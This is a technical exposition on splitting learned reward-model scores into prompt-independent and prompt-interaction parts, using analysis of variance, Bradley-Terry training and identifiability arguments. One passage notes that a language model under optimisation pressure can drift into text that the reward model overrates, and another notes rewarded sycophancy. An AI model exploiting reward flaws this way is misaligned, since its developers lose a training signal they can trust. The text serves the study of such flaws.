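# Decomposing learned rewards into prompt-independent and prompt-interaction components

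## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and analysis of variance

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a numerical score r(x, y). A higher score should mean a better response to that prompt. Developers use these scores to train large language models and to choose among several answers from the same model. Because the score depends on both the prompt and the response, some of its variation may come from the response alone and some from how the response fits the prompt. Analysis of variance, a statistical method from the 1920s, gives a precise definition of how much each contributes.

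### From comparisons to scores

Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may be unable to decide between scores of 7.3 and 8.1 and still confidently pick the more accurate or safer of two responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such choices. Lambert (2025) breaks it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

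Each item of preference data consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one that the rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as an exponential, p_i = exp(r_i), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). For two responses to the same prompt it becomes

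P(y1 preferred to y2 under x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means a rater should choose y1 about 88% of the time. Zhao defends the model only as a tractable likelihood for comparisons, and using it does not require believing that human values are literally a single number passed through a logistic curve. Real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement among raters.

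Training then consists in making the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the Bradley-Terry loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

and the training procedure lowers its average over the data. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, falls to 0.13 at a gap of 2, and rises to 2.13 if the gap is 2 in the wrong direction. Its slope in the gap is σ(gap) − 1, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has little further influence. Only the gap enters the formula, never the two scores separately.

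A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer added. The language model reads the prompt and the response together, and the linear layer converts its internal state at the last token (the last unit of text) into the score. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that reward models start from a language model because a useful score requires an understanding of the prompt and of whether the response is appropriate to it, which a language model already has. This architecture gives the reward model access to the prompt but does not guarantee that the scores depend on it.

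*BiasReducer* (2026) names the two main uses of a finished reward model in one sentence: its scores can pick the best of a set of candidate responses, or serve as the reward signal in training. The first goes by the name of best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The second use needs a brake, because a language model under pressure to raise its score can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, and β for the price of departure. Zhao proves that the best attainable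 π is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Practical training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that the scores shift the reference model's probabilities toward high-scoring responses, more strongly when β is small.

Developers also use reward models to filter datasets that span many prompts, which means comparing the scores of responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding a constant to all the scores under one prompt can change which responses are kept, although it does not change any best-of-N choice.

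### One answer for everybody, or an answer for each reader

Suppose that a child and a botanist both ask how plants make their food, and that two answers are at hand, one simple and one technical. A reward model can score each answer under each request, which gives four numbers. One model might produce these:

| | Simple answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Child's request | 3 | 1 |
| Botanist's request | 3 | 1 |

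Another might produce these:

| | Simple answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Child's request | 3 | 1 |
| Botanist's request | 1 | 3 |

The overall average and every row average are 2 in both tables. In the table where the simple answer always wins, the simple column averages 3 and the technical column averages 1. Statisticians call this a main effect, which is the effect of one factor (here the response) averaged over the values of the other (here the prompt). The column averages account for all the variation in this table. In the table where the order reverses, the scores vary just as much, but both columns average 2, so neither factor has a main effect. All of that variation is interaction, which means that the effect of the response depends on the prompt.

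The child's row is the same in both tables, so comparing the two answers only under the child's request gives a reward gap of 2 in either case. This comparison cannot distinguish a model that rewards answers suited to the reader from one that rewards simple answers for every reader.

*RMGAP* (2026) provides a close real counterpart to the reversing pattern. Its benchmark starts with four responses that differ in style, and a language model writes a matching request for each. In one example about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model without interaction would rank the four responses in the same order for every request, so it could put the intended response first for only one of the four. Three released Skywork-Reward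 models averaged between 64.66 and 69.97 on this benchmark, which suggests that they capture some of the interaction but not all of it.

### The four-term decomposition

Most tables mix the two patterns, and the rows may differ in level as well. The general form is

r(x, y) = m + a(x) + g(y) + h(x, y).

Let X be a prompt and Y a response, drawn independently from distributions the analyst chooses.

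- m is the overall mean, the average of r(X, Y).
- a(x), the prompt term, is the average of r(x, Y) over responses, minus m.
- g(y), the response term, is the average of r(X, y) over prompts, minus m.
- h(x, y), the interaction term, is what remains: r(x, y) − m − a(x) − g(y).

Every term is nonzero in the following example. For the child's request, the simple answer scores 6 and the technical answer scores 2. For the botanist's, the simple answer scores 1 and the technical answer scores 3. The overall mean is 3. The row means are 4 for the child and 2 for the botanist, so a is +1 for the child and −1 for the botanist. The column means are 3.5 for the simple answer and 2.5 for the technical one, so g is +0.5 for the simple answer and −0.5 for the technical one. The remainder, h, is +1.5 where the answer suits the reader and −1.5 where it does not. The terms for the simple answer to the child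 add up to its score, 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 6.

By definition, a(X) averages to zero over prompts and g(Y) averages to zero over responses. The interaction term h(X, y) averages to zero over prompts for each fixed y, and h(x, Y) averages to zero over responses for each fixed x. These conditions make the split unique. Without them, one could add 5 to the score of the simple answer in g and subtract 5 from it in h, which would change the split but not the rewards. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, illustrate this problem with the logical operations AND and OR, which look like two distinct kinds of interaction. Under the zero-mean conditions, each consists of main effects plus the same reversing pattern, with the same strength.

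For reward models, their example implies that a nonzero g does not show that any part of the model computes a value from the response alone, because g describes an average. Take a model that gives 1 point to a simple answer for a child and 0 in the other three cells. In ordinary speech this is a pure matching rule, since the point depends on reader and answer together. But the simple answer averages 0.5 over the two requests and the technical one averages 0, so g is ±0.25. Since a and h are also ±0.25, the response term is as large as the interaction term.

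The zero-mean conditions have a further consequence, which gives the method its name. The variance of the score is the average of (a + g + h)², and on multiplying out, the cross terms vanish. The average of a(X)g(Y) is the product of two zero averages, because X and Y are independent. For a(X)h(X, Y), hold the prompt fixed and average over responses: a stays constant and h averages to zero. The same argument with the roles exchanged disposes of g(Y)h(X, Y). Hence

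Var r = Var a + Var g + Var h.

In the mixed table the three variances are 1, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 3.5, the variance of the four scores. This sum requires prompts and responses to be independent. When they are dependent, as questions and their own answers are, the total also includes covariances between the components. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) covers this case.

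This decomposition is not specific to reward models. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces analysis of variance to a 1923 paper in which Fisher and Mackenzie split the variance of a quantity over a finite grid of factors. Owen credits the extension to general functions of independent inputs to Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), which studied averages over subsets of a sample. Statisticians also attribute this extension to Sobol', who in 1969 reached the same terms by expanding a function in a fixed set of basis functions and collecting the pieces that belong to each group of inputs.

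For a reward model the most useful summary leaves the prompt term out. Subtract the scores of two responses under one prompt, and both m and a(x) cancel:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = [g(y1) − g(y2)] + [h(x, y1) − h(x, y2)].

If the analyst draws y1 and y2 independently, the first bracket has variance 2 Var g and the second 2 Var h. The brackets are uncorrelated, because for any fixed pair of responses the second averages to zero over prompts. So the fraction

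S = Var g / (Var g + Var h),

the response share, is the part of the variance of reward gaps that comes from the responses alone. It is 1 in the table where the simple answer always wins, 0 in the table where the order reverses, and 0.25/2.5 = 0.1 in the mixed one. Readers who know sensitivity analysis may recognise the ingredients. Sobol' defined a lower index for an input, which counts its main effect only, and an upper index, which adds every interaction it takes part in. S is the lower index of the response divided by its upper index.

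### Why the split matters

Put the four terms into Zhao's formula for the best attainable language model. The factors exp(m/β) and exp(a(x)/β) are the same for all responses to a prompt, so they drop out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, and what remains is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(g(y)/β) · exp(h(x, y)/β).

(The substitution is a one-line calculation, not a result from the monograph.) The factor with g changes a response's weight by the same proportion under every prompt. With β = 1, a reward model that always scores the simple answer 2 points higher multiplies the odds of that answer over the technical one by e², about 7.4, for both the child and the botanist. A reward model with the reversing pattern multiplies these odds by about 7.4 for the child and divides them by the same factor for the botanist.

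Training might produce too much of the first kind. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (NeurIPS 2025), Mao, Xu and colleagues note that the space of responses is vastly larger than any dataset, so different training examples typically contain different response pairs. The loss falls as the score gap within each pair grows, which can happen even if the model "only considers the responses and totally ignores the prompts". In an extreme case, suppose that no response occurs in more than one pair, and that every chosen response scores c and every rejected one −c, whatever the prompt. Each gap is then 2c and each loss is log(1 + exp(−2c)), which goes to zero as c grows. The model can therefore fit the training data arbitrarily well with S equal to 1.

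Comparing the same two responses under two prompts that call for opposite choices can reveal a reward model that ignores the prompt. Suppose the simple answer is better for a child and the other answer is better for a botanist. If the model gives the simple answer a fixed lead of d points, the loss is −log σ(d) on the child's pair and −log σ(−d) on the botanist's. The sum is smallest at d = 0, where it is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A model that scores the better answer 2 points higher under each prompt has a total loss of about 0.25 on the same pairs. This difference shows up in the loss only if the dataset contains pairs like these.

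The argument shows that a reward model can fit its comparisons without using the prompt, but not that real reward models do so. Unlike a lookup table, a real reward model contains a language model that has already learned a great deal about which answers go with which questions. Mao and colleagues nonetheless argue that existing reward models overlook the prompt. They propose separating the reward into "prompt-free" and "prompt-related" parts, which they define using information theory instead of averages. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition (2026)* similarly distinguishes the intention in a prompt from features of a response that do not depend on context.

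Both g and h can contain desirable and undesirable preferences. Clear grammar deserves credit under nearly any prompt, so it belongs in g. *BiasReducer* targets biases that include length, confidence and sycophancy. Length is visible in the response alone, but whether an answer flatters the user depends on what the user said, so h can include a preference for flattery.

Computing these shares for a particular reward model starts with choosing the prompts and responses, because every average above runs over them and a different choice gives different terms. The next step is to establish which terms the training comparisons determine. Scoring the responses under the prompts and estimating the variances from a finite table makes sense only after that, and interpreting a large or small S comes last.

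## Choosing the prompts and responses to average over

The reference distribution is the distribution of prompts and responses that the decomposition averages over. A value of the response share S means little unless the reader knows this distribution.

### One set of scores, many shares

Take again the table in which the simple answer scores 6 for the child and 1 for the botanist, while the technical answer scores 2 and 3. The simple answer leads by 4 points under the child's request and trails by 2 under the botanist's. Let the child's request make up a fraction p of the prompts. The average gap is then 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2, and the variance of the gap over prompts is 36p(1 − p). With only two responses, Var g is a constant times the square of the average gap, and Var h is the same constant times the variance of the gap. Hence

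S = (6p − 2)² / ((6p − 2)² + 36p(1 − p)).

S changes with the mix of requests, even though the reward model's four scores stay the same. When children and botanists send equal numbers of requests, S is 0.1, as before. It is 0 when a third of requests come from children and 0.78 when nine in ten do, and it approaches 1 as the botanists' share approaches zero.

The choice of responses can matter as much, because a few terrible answers in the pool can make a reward model look as if it hardly used the prompt. If the two requests stay equally common and we add a third response, a string of gibberish that scores −10 under both, Var g rises from 0.25 to 37.7, Var h falls from 2.25 to 1.7, and S rises from 0.1 to 0.96.

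Lengerich and colleagues encountered the same problem when they trained an additive model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights they gave to different combinations of inputs. They conclude that the weights should match the true data distribution. This advice is hard to apply to reward models, because nearly every response in the true distribution occurs with only one prompt.

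### When each response belongs to a prompt

A person or language model wrote each response in a preference dataset for a particular prompt, called its original prompt. For example, an explanation of photosynthesis appears with questions about plants and almost never with questions about mortgages. Prompt and response are therefore strongly dependent, but the proof that the variances add assumes they are independent.

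Suppose, for example, that a reward model ignores the prompt and gives the simple answer 3 and the technical answer 1. The child's request is paired with the simple answer in 40% of the data and with the technical answer in 10%, and these proportions are reversed for the botanist's request. The child's request then has an average score of 2.6 and the botanist's 1.4, only because the child's is more often paired with the higher-scoring answer. Subtracting the overall mean of 2 gives a prompt term a of ±0.6, although the prompt has no effect on the score. The response term g is ±1, which is correct. The remainder h is −0.6 for both of the child's pairs and +0.6 for both of the botanist's, which cancels the false prompt term. The variances of a, g and h are 0.36, 1 and 0.36. They add up to 1.72, although the scores have a variance of 1, and the response share is 0.74 instead of 1.

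Hooker proposed a remedy in 2007 under the name of generalised functional ANOVA. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, restate it as an optimisation problem. Among all sums of terms, choose the one with the smallest average squared distance from the function, where the average follows the joint distribution of the inputs. The choice is subject to hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own inputs. With a prompt and a response as the two inputs, the requirement on h is that it average to zero over the responses that accompany each prompt and over the prompts that accompany each response, in the proportions of the data. The terms a and g each average to zero but may be correlated with each other, so

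Var r = Var a + Var g + Var h + 2 Cov(a, g).

In the example, the solution is a = 0, g = ±1 and h = 0, as it should be.

For a finite table, Lengerich and colleagues reach this solution by a procedure they call purification. Each cell has a weight. A pass moves the weighted mean of every row from the interaction table into the prompt term, then the weighted mean of every column into the response term. The second step disturbs the row means, so the passes repeat until all the means are zero. In the example, the first pass assigns 0.6 to the child's request and only 0.64 to the simple answer. Each further pass removes 64% of the remaining error, so the prompt term falls to 0.22 and then 0.08, while the response term rises to 0.87 and then 0.95. With equal weights, a single pass is enough. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of passes grows only logarithmically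 with the accuracy required.

Nearly empty cells cause problems. In the table with scores of 6, 2, 1 and 3, the 40/10 weights give a generalised interaction term of +0.6 in the two common cells and −2.4 in the two rare ones, with a variance of 1.44. If the rare cells together make up 1% of the data, the variance drops to 0.09 and S rises to 0.74. If they are empty, the data contain only the simple answer for the child, which scores 6, and the technical answer for the botanist, which scores 3. It is then impossible to determine whether the 3-point difference comes from the prompt or the response.

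Ferrere and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the density of the inputs is everywhere above some positive constant. Preference data are far from meeting this condition, since most responses occur once, with one prompt. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) adds the practical objection that Hooker's method requires estimating the joint density, which is hard with many input variables and especially hard for pairs of texts.

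Unlike an analyst of hospital records, an analyst of reward models can construct the reference distribution instead of estimating it from data, because a reward model will score any response under any prompt.

### Four candidate distributions

The table sets out four choices for n responses and k prompts.

| Choice | Quantity that plays the part of the response term, up to a constant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
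| Independent draws | Average of r(X, y) over a common pool of prompts | n × k scores |
| Likely prompts | Average of r(X, y) over prompts weighted by P(x given y) | n × k scores and as many generation probabilities |
| Generic prompt | r(x₀, y) for one fixed prompt x₀ | n scores |
| Related prompts | Average of r(X, y) over prompts that all n responses could sensibly answer | n × k scores, plus writing and checking the prompts |

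**Independent draws** meet every condition of the four-term decomposition, so the variances add up and S has its exact meaning, but most of the resulting prompt-response pairs make no sense. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for tabular data, where averaging over one input while ignoring its link with the others evaluates the model at unrealistic combinations. The results can be inaccurate, especially for flexible models such as neural networks. Reward models have learned from pairs of responses that were both attempts at the prompt. A model will still return a score for an essay on photosynthesis under a question about mortgages, but its training did little to determine what that score should be. Mao and colleagues consider response pairs placed under a different prompt to be meaningful queries.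 That is reasonable when the new prompt gives some reason to prefer one of the responses, but a question about mortgages gives little reason to prefer one essay on photosynthesis over another.

**Likely prompts** keep the inputs natural. By Bayes' rule, the weight of prompt x for response y is proportional to P(x) · P(y given x), and an analyst who can run the language model that wrote the response can compute the second factor. But the weight tends to concentrate on the original prompt. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and the original prompt makes each of them 10% more probable than any other prompt does. The response is then 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as probable under its original prompt. Even against a million equally common alternatives, the original prompt carries more than 99% of the weight. The average is then almost the same as the score under the original prompt, which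 leaves almost no interaction to measure.

When generation probabilities are unavailable, Mao and colleagues assign a fixed weight p to the original prompt and divide the remaining weight equally among the others. They note that at p = 1 the entire preference counts as prompt-free, and they defend this as a pessimistic estimate. Setting p = 1 makes S equal to 1 by construction.

Mao and colleagues raise a different objection to the plain conditional average, the mean of r(X, y) over P(x given y), in their Appendix B. Suppose two responses have the same distribution of likely prompts. On a rare set of prompts, with total probability 0.001, the first response scores 1,000,000 and the second scores 0. On all other prompts, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, so the first response appears far better, although the second wins under 99.9% of the prompts.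 Mao and colleagues attribute the problem to the Bradley-Terry model, in which any constant can be added to all the scores for a prompt without changing the predicted preferences. Scores under different prompts may therefore have different scales and meanings, and should not be combined. They average preference probabilities instead, which gives the first response about a 27% chance of winning in this example.

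This diagnosis explains less of the example than it seems to. Both responses have the same distribution of prompts, so adding a constant to all the scores under a prompt raises both averages equally and doesn't change the difference between them. The problem comes from a gap of a million points on a few prompts, which affects independent draws just as much. The fix is to look at the distribution of the gaps before averaging them. The constants do distort the comparison when two responses have different likely prompts, as they usually do, because a response can then get a high average just because all scores under its prompt are high.

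**A generic prompt** is the baseline that takes the least computation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used "Please respond.", "Write something." and an empty prompt. Subtracting the generic prompt's score r(x₀, y) from r(x, y) shows how the real prompt changes the score, but the result depends heavily on x₀. In the 6, 2, 1, 3 table, the simple answer scores 4 points higher than the other answer if the child's request is the baseline and 2 points lower if the botanist's is. No single prompt is guaranteed to match the average over the prompts of interest, and an empty prompt is also an unusual input. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that a fixed instruction may shift the input distribution. The variances of the baseline score and the departure from it also don't generally sum to the variance of the full reward, because the two are generally correlated.

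With **related prompts**, the analyst can draw prompts and responses independently and still get natural inputs. This requires a set of prompts and a set of responses chosen so that every response is a sensible answer to every prompt. The child's and the botanist's requests are such a set of prompts, and so are the four requests about one subject in each item of *RMGAP*. Somebody has to write and check these prompts, and automation is imperfect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model paraphrase 519 prompts, and 50 of them still had no valid paraphrase after a second attempt. Those 50 tended to be longer, with a median of 113 words against 40 for the rest. A second language model judged that 90% of the paraphrases they tested preserved the task.

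The main weakness of related prompts is that whoever writes them largely determines the share S. Paraphrases should give an S near 1 for any sensible reward model, because rewording a question should not change which response is better, while requests designed to reverse the preference should give an S near 0. S is therefore informative only when reported with what the prompts were meant to change.

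### Score levels and reward gaps

Independent draws have another drawback, which is easier to miss than the absurd pairs. Suppose that two people each answer a question about plants and two others each answer a question about loans. Responses with the same original prompt are siblings. A reward model gives 10 points for being on topic, adds 1 point for the better-written sibling (A) and takes 1 point off the worse one (B):

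| | Plant answer A | Plant answer B | Loan answer A | Loan answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant question | 11 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| Loan question | 1 | −1 | 11 | 9 |

The overall mean is 5 and both row means are 5, so the prompt term is zero. The response term is +1 for each A and −1 for each B. The interaction term is +5 where the answer is on topic and −5 where it is not. Var g is 1, Var h is 25, and S is 1/26, or about 0.04. On these figures, the reward appears to depend almost entirely on whether the answer matches the question.

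Sibling answers A and B were both written for the plant question. A scores 2 points higher than B under both the plant question and the loan question. Pairing them with the loan question instead lowers both scores by 10 points, and this drop cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the analysis covers only these two answers, the prompt term is ±5, the response term is ±1, and the interaction is zero, so S is 1. The 10 points have moved into the prompt term, which cancels out of reward gaps.

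Both values of S are correct for their reference distributions. In the full table, two different responses drawn at random are usually a plant answer and a loan answer, and a reward model is rarely needed to choose between those. Best-of-N sampling and preference training compare responses written for the same prompt, and the prompt does not affect how this reward model compares them.

The same cancellation occurs whenever a wrong prompt x lowers a response's score by an amount that depends only on x and the response's original prompt. Siblings then lose the same amount, so the gap between their scores stays the same. A reward model can therefore have a large mismatch penalty, which is the average fall in a response's score when another prompt replaces its original one, even if the prompt affects none of the comparisons that matter in use.

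The size of the distortion also depends on the number of subjects. Suppose the table covers K unrelated questions with equal numbers of answers, and being on topic is worth M points. A fraction 1/K of the cells is on topic, so matching contributes M²(K − 1)/K² to Var h. With M = 10 and Var g = 1, as above, S is 0.04 for two questions, 0.10 for ten and 0.50 for a hundred, while the gap between siblings stays at 2. S rises here only because on-topic cells become rarer. The analyst can prevent this by giving the original prompt a fixed share of the scores, for example by scoring each response under its own prompt and four others.

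Real reward models show signs of both patterns. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted the scores of responses under their own prompts, other prompts and generic ones, the match between a response and its own prompt was the largest term, at 4 to 18 times the response effect. Mao and colleagues instead measured score gaps between sibling responses. For the released model QRM-Llama3-8B, these gaps stayed centred near their original values when random prompts replaced the right ones. This does not conflict with the first result, which concerns score levels rather than gaps.

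A stable reward gap between two responses under random prompts also doesn't prove that a reward model scores them badly under relevant prompts. Suppose the responses are a simple and a technical answer about photosynthesis. A question about loans gives no reason to reverse their ranking. A model that scores the technical answer higher for a botanist can therefore show the same gap under the loan question as a model that scores the simple answer higher for everybody.

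When the question is about preference, the analyst should therefore cross sibling responses with related prompts. For each of many original prompts, the analyst takes several sibling responses, collects prompts that all of them could sensibly answer, and scores every response under every prompt. This gives one small crossed table per original prompt. The analyst then decomposes each table separately, averages Var g and Var h over the tables, and computes the ratio from those averages. Any score shared by all the siblings under a prompt goes into the prompt term of its own table, so it cannot inflate h.

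The prompts should include some that are known to change which response is better. Mao and colleagues made such prompts easily by appending a request for a response "as long as possible" or "as short as possible", whichever favoured the response that had originally lost. Unrelated prompts are still useful for checking that a reward model detects when a response has nothing to do with the question.

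### Interactions that depend on the scale

Even for fixed prompts and responses, the size of the interaction depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the simple answer scores 4 for the child and 1 for the botanist, and the technical answer scores 1 and 0. The simple answer leads by 3 for the child and by 1 for the botanist, so there is an interaction, and S is 0.8. If we take the square root of every score, the simple answer scores 2 and 1, and the technical answer scores 1 and 0. The order of the scores is unchanged, but the simple answer now leads by 1 in both cases, so there is no interaction and S is 1. Squaring the new scores reverses this, so rescaling can also create an interaction.

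Psychologists have argued over this for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered experiments in which recall falls faster in one condition than in another, and asked whether forgetting is really faster there. He drew four curves that might link the quality of a memory to the probability of recall. The interaction persisted under two of them, disappeared under the third and reversed under the fourth. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example in which the same 10 km/h increase in speed on a 100 km trip saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

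A strictly increasing transformation cannot remove an interaction in which two responses change order between prompts. If the simple answer scores higher for the child and lower for the botanist, the gap stays positive for one prompt and negative for the other, whereas without an interaction the gaps would be equal. Loftus also counts reversals across prompts, in which one response scores higher under the first prompt than under the second and another response does the opposite. These don't matter for a Bradley-Terry reward model, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt can create or remove them without changing any preference.

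The same reservation applies to another test that Loftus describes, for tables with at least three rows and three columns. Suppose the prompts are numbered 1 to 3 and the responses are labeled A, B and C. If some increasing transformation made the scores additive, then r(3, B) > r(2, C) and r(2, A) > r(1, B) would imply r(3, A) > r(1, C), because adding the two transformed inequalities cancels the contributions of prompt 2 and response B. Measurement theorists call this condition double cancellation. If it fails, no increasing transformation can remove the interaction, even if no order reverses. But each inequality compares scores under different prompts, so arbitrary constants can determine the test's result.

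The Bradley-Terry model does single out one scale. Since σ(t)/(1 − σ(t)) = exp(t),

log [P(y1 preferred) / P(y2 preferred)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers y1, so having no interaction means that the odds between any two responses are the same under every prompt. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the odds but not S, because it multiplies both variances by the same factor.

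Probabilities can suggest an interaction that is absent from the log-odds. Suppose an analyst reports how often each answer would beat some fixed third answer to the same request. The log-odds for the simple and technical answers are 1 and −1 for the child, and 4 and 2 for the botanist, so the gap is 2 for both. In probabilities, the simple answer leads by 46 percentage points for the child (73% against 27%) but by only 10 for the botanist (98% against 88%), which looks like a strong interaction. Loftus makes the general point that knowing a curve is S-shaped helps no more in interpreting interactions than knowing only that it rises.

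Log-odds are the natural scale only for reward models that learned from comparisons. Three of the six main reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested learned from ratings of single responses. A rating scale has a top and a bottom, so two good answers to an easy question may both be rated near the top. That narrows the gap between them and produces an interaction that is weak evidence of what raters prefer. Very large gaps need caution even in Bradley-Terry models. Gaps of 8 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 99.97% and 99.995%, which are too close to distinguish with any ordinary preference dataset, yet the difference of 2 points counts in full towards Var h.

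Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the responses to each prompt, so transforming the scores can change S without changing which responses are chosen. For this use, the analyst should report both S and how often two siblings switch order from one related prompt to another. This rate stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores.

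## What Bradley-Terry training determines and what it leaves open

Anyone with access to a reward model can compute its response share S by scoring responses under any prompts they choose, but this does not show that the preference data determined that value. If two reward functions assign the same probabilities to all the recorded choices but differ in S, the data cannot distinguish between them, and the trained model's S comes from something else. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity when all the functions that fit equally well, even with unlimited data, give it the same value.

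Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the changes to a reward function that leave the distribution of the data the same, then check whether any of them alters the quantity of interest. For S, this method shows that adding a constant to all the scores under a prompt has no effect, but changing the scores of responses under prompts they never appeared with can change it.

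### A free constant for every prompt

Adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to a reward r(x, y) gives a new reward, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Like a(x), c(x) cancels from the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so r and r′ fit any set of within-prompt comparisons equally well. Zhao gives this proof and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

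Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for sequential decisions, in which a person compares whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Unlimited noisy comparisons determine the total reward of every possible trajectory up to a single constant. The constant is the same for all starting states because the person can compare trajectories that begin in different states. In a preference dataset, the prompt corresponds to the starting state, and both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

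To derive the effect on the decomposition, let X and Y be independent, and let c̄ be the average of c(X).

- The overall mean m rises by c̄.
- The prompt term a(x) rises by c(x) − c̄.
- The average of r′(X, y) over prompts is higher than that of r(X, y) by c̄. Subtracting the new overall mean takes c̄ away again, so g(y) stays the same.
- The changes in m and a(x) add up to c(x), so h(x, y) stays the same too.

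S depends only on g and h, so adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores does not change it, but does change the response's fraction of the total variance. In the table with scores of 6, 2, 1 and 3, this fraction is 0.25/3.5, or about 0.07. Subtracting 2 points from both of the child's original scores raises it to 0.1, while adding 10 points to both lowers it to 0.006. S is 0.1 in all three cases. If a model learned only from within-prompt comparisons, a fraction of its total variance depends on constants that the data did not determine.

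### A prompt-blind function with the same likelihood

Most responses in a preference dataset occur with a single prompt. Let x0(y) be the original prompt of response y, and define

r0(x, y) = r(x0(y), y).

This function gives a response the score it has under its original prompt, whatever prompt now accompanies it. In a training pair, the prompt x is the original prompt of both responses, so

r0(x, y1) − r0(x, y2) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2),

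and r0 has the same likelihood as r. But r0 does not vary with x. Its prompt term and its interaction term are zero, and its response share is 1 unless all its scores are equal. Every reward function has a counterpart of this kind, even one that matches answers to readers perfectly. (This is a short derivation from the Bradley-Terry formula, not a theorem of Skalse and colleagues.)

The data do not favour a high S either. Take again the plant question and the loan question, each with two sibling answers, A and B. In both cases the raters' choices imply that A leads B by 2 points. The comparisons then determine the gaps only where question and answers belong together:

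| | Plant answer A | Plant answer B | Loan answer A | Loan answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant question | 1 | −1 | t | −t |
| Loan question | t | −t | 1 | −1 |

No rater compared the loan answers under the plant question or the plant answers under the loan question, so t can be any number. The row means are zero, the response term is ±(1 + t)/2 and the interaction term is ±(1 − t)/2. Hence

S = (1 + t)² / ((1 + t)² + (1 − t)²).

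S is 1 at t = 1, 0.5 at t = 0 and 0 at t = −1. More labels on the same pairs would not narrow this range.

Skalse and colleagues find the same kind of freedom in sequential problems, where comparisons do not constrain the reward for a transition that no possible trajectory reaches. If someone uses the learned reward in an environment with very different reachable states, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some equally good fits over others.

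Unlimited sampling would in principle remove the problem, because a language model usually gives every response some probability under every prompt. But Zhao notes that these probabilities can be extremely small. In the earlier example, a 200-token response was 190 million times as probable under its original prompt as under another, so no real dataset will contain it under both by chance.

Absolute ratings do not determine the split either. Because r0 agrees with r on every prompt-response pair in the data, it fits any labels on those pairs as well as r does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski write the squared error on a group of rated responses to one prompt as the sum of the error in the differences among the responses and the squared difference between the group's mean score and its mean rating. The second term removes the freedom to add c(x), which matters for comparing scores across prompts.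 Both terms are the same for r and r0. Ratings therefore fix the average score of a prompt's responses, but a high average could still come from the prompt or from the responses.

### Responses that recur

Some answers occur under many prompts. If raters prefer "Yes" to "No" for one question and the reverse for another, a reward function that ignores the prompt cannot fit both preferences.

Stock refusals also recur across prompts, but comparisons involving them may not show whether the reward depends on the prompt. Suppose a refusal loses to a soup recipe by 3 points under one prompt and beats instructions for picking a lock by 4 points under another. A prompt-blind function fits both results by scoring the refusal 0, the recipe 3 and the lock-picking instructions −4. Because the recipe and the instructions each occur only once, their scores can take whatever values fit the two margins.

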